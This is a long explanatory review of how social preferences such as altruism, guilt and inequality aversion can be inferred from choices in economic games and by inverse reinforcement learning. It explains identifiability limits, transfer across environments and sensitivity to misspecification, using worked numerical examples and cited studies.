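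The benchmark makes the gain look larger than it is. A person's personality and age are the same in all ten trust games, so they cannot explain why someone repays trust when it is cheap but not when it is expensive. The utility function's predictions do change with the cost. A rule that treated everyone alike and assumed that fewer people repay trust as the cost rises would therefore also beat the benchmark. The regressions don't include such a rule, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from knowing the individual. The clear difference between the strong altruists and everyone else shows that some of it does.

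In a large and varied sample of the Danish population, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (*Distributional preferences explain individual behavior across games and time*) also found that preferences over how money is divided predicted behaviour in a trust game and a public goods game better than any of 21 other characteristics. People who were benevolent when ahead were more trustworthy and contributed more. Blanco and colleagues had looked for this link between beta and contributions but could not establish it with 61 people. However, demographic and personality variables explained so little in Zurich that a measure could predict better than they do and still predict poorly.

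### Predictions for games that nobody played

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) added a moral motive to the utility function. They estimated how much people care about unequal payoffs and how much weight they give to a question associated with Immanuel Kant: what would happen if everyone acted as I do? They found that two or three types described their participants well, and that every type gave some weight to this question.

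In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) used estimates from that experiment's data to predict what 96 of its participants would do in two games they had not played, a standard dictator game and a standard ultimatum game. The experiment's 136 participants, mostly students at Tilburg University, had made choices in 18 games: six prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six simplified ultimatum games.

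The average predicted gift in the dictator game was 16% of the money, while other studies have found averages of 28% and 40%. For the ultimatum game, the estimates implied that people would accept any offer above about 3%, while people in an earlier study demanded about 33%. The predictions did reproduce a qualitative pattern from that study, in which the people who reject low offers include both generous givers and people who give nothing.

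Part of the gap may come from the games used to estimate preferences. In the simplified ultimatum games, a responder could punish an 85–15 split by rejecting it and give up only 5 points, receiving 10 instead of 15, yet 81% of participants accepted. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also note that participants chose for both roles before knowing which one they would have, and that people tend to be more prosocial under this uncertainty.

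The assumed value of money matters at least as much. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used a logarithmic function, in which the first few points are worth far more than later ones, so even a tiny offer is attractive. With a single set of parameters for all 96 people, the predicted threshold for accepting an offer was 1.4% of the money. If every point were worth the same, the threshold with those parameters would be about 13%. The 13% figure isn't a proper forecast, because the parameters were estimated with the logarithmic function, but it shows how strongly the threshold depends on the value of payoffs close to zero. The original games, where every payoff was positive, give little information about that value.

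The comparison figures come from other people in other experiments, so they can test only the predicted averages, not whether predictions for individuals improve. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe treat the comparison as qualitative. The predicted averages could be wrong even if the predicted ranking of people is right, as happened with the second movers at Royal Holloway. To test predictions for individuals, researchers would have to give the standard games to the same people whose parameters they had estimated.

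## What can choices in a single setting never reveal?

Several utility functions can predict exactly the same choices in one context but different choices in others. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Repeated measurement reduces the noise that explains some of the failures described so far, but this problem would remain even if people never made a careless choice and a researcher could watch them in that context forever.

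### Two people who split £10 alike

Suppose Anna and Ben each divide £10 with a stranger and may keep any amount x from £5 to £10. Anna is an altruist who values each pound the stranger gets at 0.4 of a pound of her own. Ben is inequality averse, with a guilt parameter of 0.2. The stranger gets 10 − x, so Ben is ahead by 2x − 10.

Anna's utility = x + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + 0.6x

Ben's utility = x − 0.2(2x − 10) = 2 + 0.6x

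Keeping one more pound is worth 0.6 to both of them. In the usual model of noisy choice, known as softmax, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(utility/noise), where a larger noise value makes choices more random. The constants 4 and 2 multiply the score of every option by the same factor, so they cancel when we divide by the total. If Anna and Ben are equally noisy, they keep each amount with the same probability, and no number of repetitions will tell them apart. The same goes for any altruist and anyone whose guilt parameter is half the altruist's weight, because handing over a pound closes the gap by two. (If the noise is unknown as well, a selfish person who chooses with 1.67 times as much noise also fits.)

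Their choices differ when the total payout isn't fixed. Suppose one option pays the chooser £10 and the other person £4, while a second pays the chooser £9 and the other person £7.

| | £10 and £4 | £9 and £7 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.6 | 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 11.8 |
| Ben | 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.8 | 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 8.6 |

Anna leans towards the second option and Ben towards the first. With a noise value of 1, Anna picks the second option 55% of the time and Ben picks it 45% of the time. With a noise value of 0.1, Anna picks it 88% of the time and Ben 12%.

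If Anna gives up £1 so that another person gets £3 more, and Ben declines to, their choices show only that Anna cares more about the other person than Ben does. The trade appeals to anyone who gives the other person's payoff more than a third of the weight they give their own. While Ben is ahead, his utility is 0.8 times his own payoff plus 0.2 times the other person's, so he ranks options like an altruist with a weight of 0.25. Someone with a guilt parameter of 2/7, or about 0.29, would rank all options that leave them ahead exactly as Anna does.

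Choices can separate altruism from inequality aversion only if the other person is ahead in at least one option. Suppose the options are £5 each, or £4.50 for the chooser and £9 for the other person. Anna's utilities are 7 and 8.1, so she gives up 50p to choose the second option. An inequality-averse person's utilities are 5 and 4.5 − 4.5α, so they should choose the equal split for any envy parameter α of zero or more, however strong their guilt.

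### When actions have later consequences

The same problem is worse in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because people also act for the sake of what comes later. An environment in IRL consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function scores what a person does in each state, and researchers assume that people try to collect as high a total as they can. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and IRL is the attempt to infer the reward function behind an observed policy.

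Suppose a woman can stay at home or walk to an elderly neighbour's house, where she can help or leave without helping. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions she might have.

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the neighbour's house | −1 | 2.6 |
| Help | 4 | 0 |
| Leave without helping | 0 | −4 |

With the first set of preferences, she dislikes the walk but values helping, and the trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. With the second, she enjoys the walk, gets nothing from helping and would hate to leave her neighbour, and the trip is also worth 2.6. Helping is worth 4 more than leaving with either set, so she behaves the same way in both places.

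The second reward function comes from the first by potential shaping. Pick any number Φ, called a potential, for each state. Then, with γ as the discount factor, add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. In the example, Φ is 4 at the neighbour's house and 0 everywhere else. Whatever a step adds for reaching a state, the next step takes away again:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

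The total changes by the same amount for every plan that starts in s₀, so the best plan stays the best.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. That result applies when the term added to the reward depends on the state a person actually reaches. A learner that stores one reward for each state and action, as is common in this research, can't represent that dependence. It attaches the extra 3.6 to walking rather than to arriving at a house where somebody needs help.

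The two reward functions in the table therefore predict different behaviour if the neighbour is away and the walk leads to an empty house. The woman stays at home under the first, because the trip is now worth −1, but goes under the second. Changing the discount factor can also make their predictions differ. At 0.2, the trip to an occupied house is worth −1 + 0.2 × 4 = −0.2 under the first and still 2.6 under the second. In general, potential shaping can change behaviour in a new environment if actions lead to different places there, or if the discount factor differs from the one used to calculate the stored rewards.

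Cao and colleagues worked out how large this ambiguity is. They assume that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied, which gives the softmax rule a version for sequences of actions. A reward function r then fits an observed policy exactly if it has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, λ is the noise, and v(s) is the total value the person expects from state s onwards. The person's behaviour determines π but doesn't constrain v. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 unknown rewards, but π supplies only 400 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Someone who always picks the best action reveals even less, since a reward of zero for everything would make every action optimal,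 including the one they picked.

A learner has to fill this gap with an assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect treat v as constant, as if people cared only about immediate rewards. Such a method would infer that the woman enjoys walking.

A system that only has to imitate people in the same environment doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. Predicting their behaviour after the environment changes is harder, and Cao and colleagues compare this problem to the one the economist Robert Lucas identified in policy forecasts. Lucas argued that patterns fitted to past behaviour stop holding when a new policy changes the situation people are responding to.

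### What a second environment adds

If the same reward function produces behaviour in two environments, both sets of behaviour constrain it. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can identify the reward function up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run.

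Their test starts by writing the reward in the form above for each environment. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ × (expected v₁ of the next state) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ × (expected v₂ of the next state)

The learner knows the policies, the discount factors and where actions lead. With n states, it has 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂, and one equation for each state-action pair. Rolland and colleagues showed that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are linearly independent. The constant doesn't matter, because adding it to every reward never changes what a person does.

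The test also covers two people who want the same things and act in the same environment but differ in patience. In that case, for any quantity that varies between states, there must be some state where two available actions lead to different expected values of that quantity.

Rolland and colleagues proved that in some environments the reward can't be identified from the choices of any number of people. This happens when one part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by anyone's actions or by the rest of the state. They give the weather and the stock market as examples. In a social setting, if nothing a person does can affect a stranger's income, that person's choices can't show how much they care about it. This does no harm until a new environment gives the person some influence over that income.

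Preferences are easier to identify if we already know what matters to people. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the learner has to find only the weights. But someone must still choose the features, and different choices can fit the same data equally well. In the £10 game, a researcher who allows only for altruism will find a weight of 0.4, while one who allows only for guilt will find 0.2, and both models will fit equally well.

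A reward can pass the rank test and still be hard to learn, because small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a version of the test for estimated probabilities. They also give a condition under which a reward that fits two environments leads to the best policy in a third without being fully identified.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses a measure of how much environments differ, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proposed in 2024. In this measure, a reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each reward. Behaviour in one environment reveals the point's position in some directions but not others. A reward learned there transfers to a second environment if the directions revealed in the first overlap enough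 with those that affect behaviour in the second. Principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, measure how far apart the hidden directions of two environments are. If the angles are small, nearly the same directions are hidden in both environments. Combining evidence from the two is then like finding where two almost parallel lines cross, because a small error in either line moves the crossing a long way.

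More data from one environment can't make up for this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error of the learned reward falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. However, they weight each error by how much it affects behaviour in that environment, so an error in a hidden direction counts as zero, however large it is.

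### Choosing what to observe

So far the learner has had to accept the environments it was given. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered a learner that faces many tasks with the same human. In each task, the human maximises the sum of a task reward, which the learner knows, and a private reward, which never changes. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parking, and the private reward might include courtesy to other drivers.

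A learner that can design the tasks can find the private reward quickly. In one construction, the human can stay in a state or move to a reference state worth zero. If the human stays, the private reward plus the task reward is at least zero, and if the human moves, the sum is at most zero. By adjusting the task reward, the learner can halve the range of possible private rewards for every state with each new task. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to estimate each one to within 0.01. The price list in the Royal Holloway dictator game works much like this, but it tries every price in turn.

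In practice, a system usually has to take tasks as they come. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the system propose a policy for each task, and the human shows the right one if the proposal falls short by more than a set tolerance ε. With d unknown reward parameters, the number of corrections is at most of the order of d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. This limits how many serious mistakes the system makes but not when it makes them, so it can still get its first unfamiliar task wrong after years of routine tasks with no corrections.

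Villin and colleagues studied an intermediate case, where the learner picks environments from a fixed list and asks for a demonstration in each. Their method first goes through the whole list, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour in at least one listed environment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with a known amount of noise. Departures from this rule add an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy.

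A proof shows that, after the first phase, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the worst loss across the listed environments, however long the list is. But an environment outside the list may depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations from the list can't remove the resulting error.

The experiments used simulated demonstrators to test the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments. In the even lists, all ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while the uneven lists mixed similar and very different ones.

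| How the learner got its demonstrations | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Went through the list first, then chose | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Went through the list in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Used one environment and inferred a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Used one environment and copied the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

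Most of the improvement on the even list came from having several environments, and choosing among them added little. Choosing made a real difference on the uneven list. The last two rows show that, with data from one environment, inferring a reward did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator's behaviour, so a learned reward function does not necessarily transfer.

In a second test with 100 small mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that went through the list did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were worth the same. Situations in which people can't get what they want can therefore reveal their other preferences.

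### Acting when several rewards fit

Sometimes a system has to act when no further data are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one reward function from the feasible set (every reward function that fits the data) and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss across the set is smallest.

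Suppose a system must decide whether the woman in the earlier example should make the trip while her neighbour is away, and it considers only the two reward functions in the table. She loses 1 by going if the first is correct, and 2.6 by staying if the second is. If the system must pick one option outright, it should choose the trip, because she then loses at most 1. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for a decision. It depends on the decision as well as the data. It is zero when the neighbour is at home, because the trip is the better choice under both reward functions. A developer could use this number to decide when a system should stop and collect more data.

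Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead averages over the feasible set of reward functions. Because rewards add up, the plan that does best under the average reward function also has the best average result. In the example, the average reward for walking is 0.8, so the system would again go.

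Both methods need a limit on how extreme the rewards may be. In the full feasible set, the potential at the neighbour's house and the reward for walking could be any number, so the worst possible loss is infinite whatever the system does. The choice of limit affects the answer. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies before the learner has seen any data. They derive limits that favour none, which removes an accidental bias but adds no evidence about what a particular person wants.

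Economists often choose a single reward function with a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) starts with this step when transferring a reward from one environment to another, then shows that estimating the reward and the new policy together makes the result less sensitive to errors in the original data than estimating one after the other. The forecast can still depend on the normalisation. In the example, giving leaving without helping a reward of zero produces the first reward function, under which the woman stays at home when her neighbour is away, whereas giving helping a reward of zero produces the second, under which she goes for a walk.

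### Separating altruism from a person's own tastes

When other people are involved, the learner has another ambiguity to deal with. A chef who prepares ingredients for a colleague may enjoy the work or may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these motives by observing the same agents in different groups. They model what an agent maximises as

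own reward + altruism level × average own reward of the others in the group

An agent with an altruism level of 0 is selfish, one with a level of 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative level wants the others to do badly.

Observing each agent in two groups can provably identify its altruism level exactly and its own reward up to a constant, provided the other members behave differently enough in the two groups for the rank test to hold. Three agents working in pairs are enough, because each agent belongs to two of the three possible pairs. If a learner sees a chef in only one pair and overestimates the chef's altruism, it can still fit the chef's choices by adjusting its estimate of how much the chef enjoys the work. That adjustment depends on what the colleague wants and does, so one that fits the chef's choices with the first colleague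 fails with the second.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agents know each other's rewards, and each is equally altruistic towards everyone. They are also in equilibrium, meaning each responds to the others' behavior as well as the noise in its choices allows.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents in random three-player games with 512 states. They scaled errors so that random guessing scores 1. Their best method, which doesn't need to assume that the agents are in equilibrium, had an error of 0.024 for altruism with data from several groups, and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Another method, which does assume equilibrium, had an error of 0.059 with a single group. The simulated agents were in equilibrium, which favored this method, and its prior assumptions about likely rewards may have ruled out many alternatives. It was less reliable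 in four-player games.

A cooking task showed what can happen if a system confuses the two motives. Three simulated chefs, all selfish or slightly antisocial, worked in pairs, and each method estimated from their behaviour what they wanted for themselves. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner, set its altruism to a chosen level and measured how well the remaining chef did. Compared with a partner that knew the true rewards, the error was 0.025 when their method learned from all three pairs and 0.330 when it learned from one. With MAMQL, an earlier method that learned from one pair, making the AI partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner acted on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted.

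Real people break at least one of these assumptions. In Groningen, participants gave more to partners with trustworthy-looking faces, so their altruism was not the same towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest future work on altruism that depends on the situation and on past events.

### If the reward itself changes

These identification results assume that a single reward function, or a fixed part of it, underlies all the data, and that the learner has the right model of how people turn rewards into choices. A second environment helps because the reward stays the same while the environment changes. If the reward changes too, a learner relying on these results will attribute that change to something else.

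Anna's case shows how this can lead a learner to a confident mistake. Suppose her altruism weight is 0.4 when she splits a fixed £10 but drops to about 0.27 when her options are £10 for herself and £4 for the other person, or £9 and £7. The first option is now worth 0.2 more to her than the second, as it is to Ben. Her choice probabilities match his in both contexts. A learner that assumes a fixed utility function and uses the second context to decide between altruism and guilt would wrongly conclude that she is guilt-averse, with a parameter of 0.2.

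A third context could expose the error. If Anna is offered a choice between £5 each and a split of £4.50 for her and £9 for the other person, she takes the split with either weight, whereas an inequality-averse person should take the £5 each. Neither fixed model fits all three choices. Extra contexts can therefore test the assumption of a fixed reward, provided there are more of them than are needed to estimate the model's parameters. But when records are short and noisy, a learner could easily mistake the misfit for carelessness.

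Evidence from games is a good reason to run this check. Mullett and colleagues found reversals between formats with identical incentives, and a fixed function of the payoffs can explain those reversals only as noise.

The alternative is to model the variation. Amin and colleagues add a known task reward to the fixed private one, and Bruhin and colleagues let the weight on another person's payoff depend on whether that person has been kind or unkind. Both approaches still hold something constant, either the private reward or the size of the response to kindness, and that constant part is what transfers. If a model gave every context its own unrelated reward function, learning the functions for ten contexts would not help with an eleventh.

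## Which differences between situations make an inferred preference misleading?

A person can care about others equally in two situations and still treat them differently, because her choices also depend on what she expects other people to do, how they have treated her, what counts as proper behaviour and whether anyone is watching. A learner that leaves out one of these factors has to attribute its effect to her preferences. The inferred preferences may fit the original situation perfectly, but they will be misleading once the missing factor changes.

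### Beliefs about others

Suppose a woman has £10 in a trust game in which the experimenter triples whatever she sends. She is completely selfish, but she expects her partner to return 40% of the tripled money. Every pound she sends should bring back £1.20, so she sends all ten.

An observer sees someone give up £1 so that a stranger, who can send money back, gets £3. The observer considers only altruism, so he infers that the giver values a pound for the stranger at more than a third of a pound for herself, since otherwise the gift wouldn't be worthwhile. In a new game, the experimenter again triples gifts, but the recipient can't send anything back. The observer predicts that the giver will give everything, but she gives nothing.

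To avoid this mistake, the observer has to take her expectations into account. Let w be the weight she puts on her partner's payoff and q the share of the tripled money she expects back. Each pound she sends changes her own expected payoff by 3q − 1 and her partner's by 3(1 − q), so she sends money if

w > (1 − 3q) / (3(1 − q))

| Share she expects back | She sends money if her weight on the partner's payoff is above |
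|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.33 |

Someone who expects 40% back should send money even if she mildly dislikes her partner. An observer who watched her do it a hundred times still could not tell which row of the table describes her.

Refusing to send money is more informative. Anyone generous enough to give when nothing can come back should also send money in the trust game, where any return is a bonus. Someone who sends nothing should therefore give nothing in the one-way game either, whatever she expects from her partner. (The exceptions are people who value a stranger's money above their own, and people who give gladly but hate being let down.)

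Sending money in a real trust game can be profitable, so it doesn't by itself show generosity. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (Popov and Thielmann, 2024) reports a game in which senders had €3 and any amount they sent was tripled. Receivers returned 48% of the tripled money on average, so each euro sent brought back about €1.44. A selfish sender who knew this would have sent everything. Senders sent €1.66 on average, which could reflect generosity, optimism about returns or a mixture of the two.

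Beliefs also change as people gain experience. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people who were still learning how a small grid of squares worked. An algorithm had to identify each person's reward function from 25 candidates, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. When the algorithm wrongly assumed that the person already knew the grid, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Modelling the person as still learning helped a lot, usually even when the details of the learning process were wrong. The earliest demonstrations caused the worst errors, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before recording them.

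A record may also lack information that the person had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can make an expert's good decisions look poor, for example in healthcare, and mislead a learner about what the expert wants. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded information that would make the decisions look optimal. The standard approach in economics, described in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to assume that the person sees more than the observer does and to treat the effect of the difference as random. This works if the missing information is unrelated to what the observer has recorded. In Groningen, people gave more to partners with trustworthy-looking faces, so a learner without the videos would misread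 their generosity if some groups had more such partners than others.

### Attitudes to risk

An observer who knows the woman's beliefs can still infer the wrong preference. Suppose she must send all £10 or none of it, and she thinks there is a 75% chance of getting £15 back and a 25% chance of getting nothing. The average return is £11.25, so a selfish person who cares only about average earnings should send the money. But if her satisfaction rises with the square root of what she has, she will keep it, because keeping is worth √10, or 3.16, and sending is worth 0.75 × √15, or 2.90.

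An observer who ignores risk can explain this refusal only by inferring that she puts a weight of −0.07 or lower on her partner's payoff. The observer would then predict that she would refuse to help a stranger even when helping did not reduce her own payoff, although a selfish person has no reason to refuse.

Risk may also help explain why cooperation in the stag hunt was nearly unrelated to giving. Those results can't distinguish a dislike of risk from pessimism about the partner, since either would make people less likely to cooperate.

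### What the other person has done

People's concern for someone depends partly on how that person has treated them. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016) measured this in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* by giving six versions of the dictator game to 560 people across two studies. In three versions, the giver lost one unit for every unit given to the partner. In the other three, the giver's payoff was fixed and only the partner's could change. Each set of three included one version in which the partner had previously helped the giver, one in which the partner had hurt the giver, and one in which they had no history.

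People gave more when giving cost them nothing, and even more after their partner had helped them. A learner trained only on exchanges between colleagues who have done each other favours will therefore overestimate how much those people would do for a stranger.

Which traits predicted giving also depended on the cost. Honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere, modest and fair, predicted giving only when it was costly, while irritability and anger predicted less giving only when it was free. This makes sense if free giving mostly reveals goodwill or spite, while costly giving reveals how people resolve a conflict between fairness and self-interest. The cost can also change who ranks as more generous. Men were more generous than women when giving was free, but women divided the money more equally overall.

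### Norms and framing

Politeness, which in this research means respecting others and following social norms, predicted giving across all of Zhao and colleagues' games. Compassion, or emotional concern for others, did not, although the researchers had expected it to matter more when giving was free. Some of what looks like concern for a partner may therefore be respect for a rule about sharing, and such rules vary from place to place. If friends always split restaurant bills equally, a learner might infer that they dislike inequality and fail to predict that they would let their boss pay for everyone at a work dinner.

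Norms can shift the parameters of a person's utility function within a single session. In the first experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024), 200 people responded to ultimatum offers of 10% to 90% of the money. They then responded to offers on behalf of another person, the "Teacher", and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have wanted. Finally, they responded to offers for themselves again.

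For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected unequal offers, even those that favoured the Teacher. These participants became more likely to reject offers that favoured themselves, with an estimated increase in the rejection rate of 0.12 for offers of 90% and 0.09 for offers of 70%. The other half, whose Teacher rejected only offers that favoured the proposer, showed no such change. Neither group became more likely to reject equal splits. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, guilt rose only in the first group.

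The final round came right after the lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the change would last or appear in a different game. Some participants may also have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Either way, a guilt parameter estimated in the first round would have been out of date by the third. (Whether choices that follow a norm express a person's own values is a separate question.)

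Framing can have a similar effect even when payoffs and partners stay the same, and it may explain some of the reversals Mullett and colleagues found between formats. If a format suggests which rule applies, such as "pay your share" or "choose the better deal", a formula that contains only payoffs will not capture that rule's influence.

### Being watched and being responsible

Popov and Thielmann give the example of a self-service coffee shop that trusts its customers to pay. Someone who pays there is probably honest. At a staffed counter, nearly everyone pays because leaving without paying would cause a scene, so a perfect payment record is almost no evidence of what a customer would do unobserved. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's donation experiments, having an assistant collect the money in person improved the prediction of street donations only slightly, and the improvement could easily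 be due to chance.

A person's share of the responsibility can matter too. Popov and Thielmann's data include a volunteer's dilemma in groups of four. If at least one person volunteers, every volunteer ends up with €2 and everyone else with €4. If nobody does, they all get nothing. In the experiment, 79% volunteered.

These choices are hard to explain with payoffs alone. If each of the other three players volunteers 79% of the time, the chance that none of them does is 0.21³, or 0.9%. Volunteering then costs a player almost €2 on average and has a 0.9% chance of earning the others €12 in total, which is worth about 11 cents on average. To volunteer, an altruist who knew how often the others volunteer would have to value a euro for them as much as about €18 for herself. A selfish player should volunteer only if she expects each of the others to do so less than about 21% of the time.

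Either many participants badly underestimated each other, or they cared about something other than the payoffs, such as not being to blame for the group's failure or doing what they thought everyone should do. A learner that considers only altruism and assumes the participants' beliefs were accurate would infer an implausibly high weight on altruism. It would then predict enormous sacrifices when a person's help is certain to make a difference.

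### Four features that could predict transfer

These causes are easy to recognise after a prediction fails. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, tried to predict in advance which traits would matter in which situations. Their framework lists four "affordances", which are features of a situation that allow particular motives to show in behaviour:

- **Exploitation.** A person can gain at someone else's expense, especially without fear of punishment. Unconditional concern for others should matter here.
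- **Reciprocity.** A person can respond to what someone else has done. This should bring out conditional concern, such as forgiveness or a desire for revenge.
- **Temporal conflict.** Short-term and long-term interests pull in different directions, so self-control should matter.
- **Dependence under uncertainty.** A person's outcome depends on what others will do, which she doesn't know. Beliefs about whether people are trustworthy should matter.

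The dictator game mainly allows exploitation. Sending money in the trust game involves both exploitation and dependence under uncertainty.

Thielmann and colleagues tested the framework in a meta-analysis of 770 studies, which covered 51 personality traits and six economic games. The average correlations between a trait and prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. Most of the traits with a significant correlation were ones the framework tied to an affordance, usually exploitation. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 7% of the differences between people in prosocial behaviour.

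Reported correlations are typically 0.70 to 0.80 when people repeat the same game but about 0.40 between different games, a difference too large for noise alone to explain.

Popov and Thielmann ran a more direct test and preregistered their predictions. They used a German online study in which 2,258 people completed questionnaires on 21 traits and, weeks later, each played one game. For each affordance, they extracted what the relevant traits had in common and used it to predict behaviour in two games. One was the spite game, a variant of the ultimatum game in which a responder who rejects an offer still keeps their own share while the proposer gets nothing.

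| What the traits had in common | Game | Differences explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional concern | Sending in the trust game | 1.7% | 0.017 |
| Unconditional concern | Public goods game | 0.7% | 0.120 |
| Conditional concern | Returning in the trust game | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Conditional concern | Responding in the spite game | 0.8% | 0.538 |
| Self-regulation | Proposing in the spite game | 0.2% | 0.520 |
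| Self-regulation | Volunteer's dilemma | 1.1% | 0.079 |
| Beliefs about others | Sending in the trust game | 1.5% | 0.024 |
| Beliefs about others | Public goods game | 1.8% | 0.035 |

Four of the eight links were statistically significant, and beliefs about others were the only tendency that predicted behaviour in both games. None of the links reached the 2.5% that Popov and Thielmann had chosen as the minimum for a meaningful effect.

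The results were weaker still for the framework's main claim, that each tendency matters more where its affordance is present. Only one of 32 comparisons between games was significant, about what chance would produce. Conditional concern even predicted sending in the trust game and offers in the spite game, though neither gives people anything to reciprocate.

This doesn't refute the framework, because the test could reliably detect only differences of 0.17 or more between correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The conditional-concern measure also captured mostly revenge and hardly any gratitude. Questionnaire answers may also predict a choice less well than earlier choices do. For now, the four affordances are useful as a checklist of differences between two situations, but a developer can't use them to predict how much each difference will reduce accuracy. They also don't include norms or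 framing as separate categories.

### When small errors become large ones

IRL must assume a rule by which preferences produce choices, and it uses that rule to infer preferences from the choices people make. The selfish sender shows what can happen when the rule is false, a problem known as misspecification. No rule describes people exactly, so it is important to know which errors are harmless.

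Misjudging the amount of noise in a person's choices is harmless because it multiplies all her inferred rewards by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a learner that assumes the softmax rule, this is the only kind of error guaranteed to preserve the full ranking of policies. If the learner needs only the best policy, the softmax assumption is good enough for any person who picks the best action more often than any other in every state, however she distributes her mistakes. If the learner instead assumes that people always choose the best action, no error in that assumption is guaranteed to be harmless.

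Villin and colleagues have a related result about transfer. Suppose a person is slightly mistaken about her goal, but a single reward function close to her true one explains her behaviour in every environment. The reward they learn then transfers about as well as her own behaviour does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The selfish sender doesn't meet this condition, because she looks like an altruist with a weight above 1/3 in the trust game and like an egoist in the one-way game.

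*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. A false belief about how much a partner will return is a mistake about where actions lead if we treat the partner as part of the environment.

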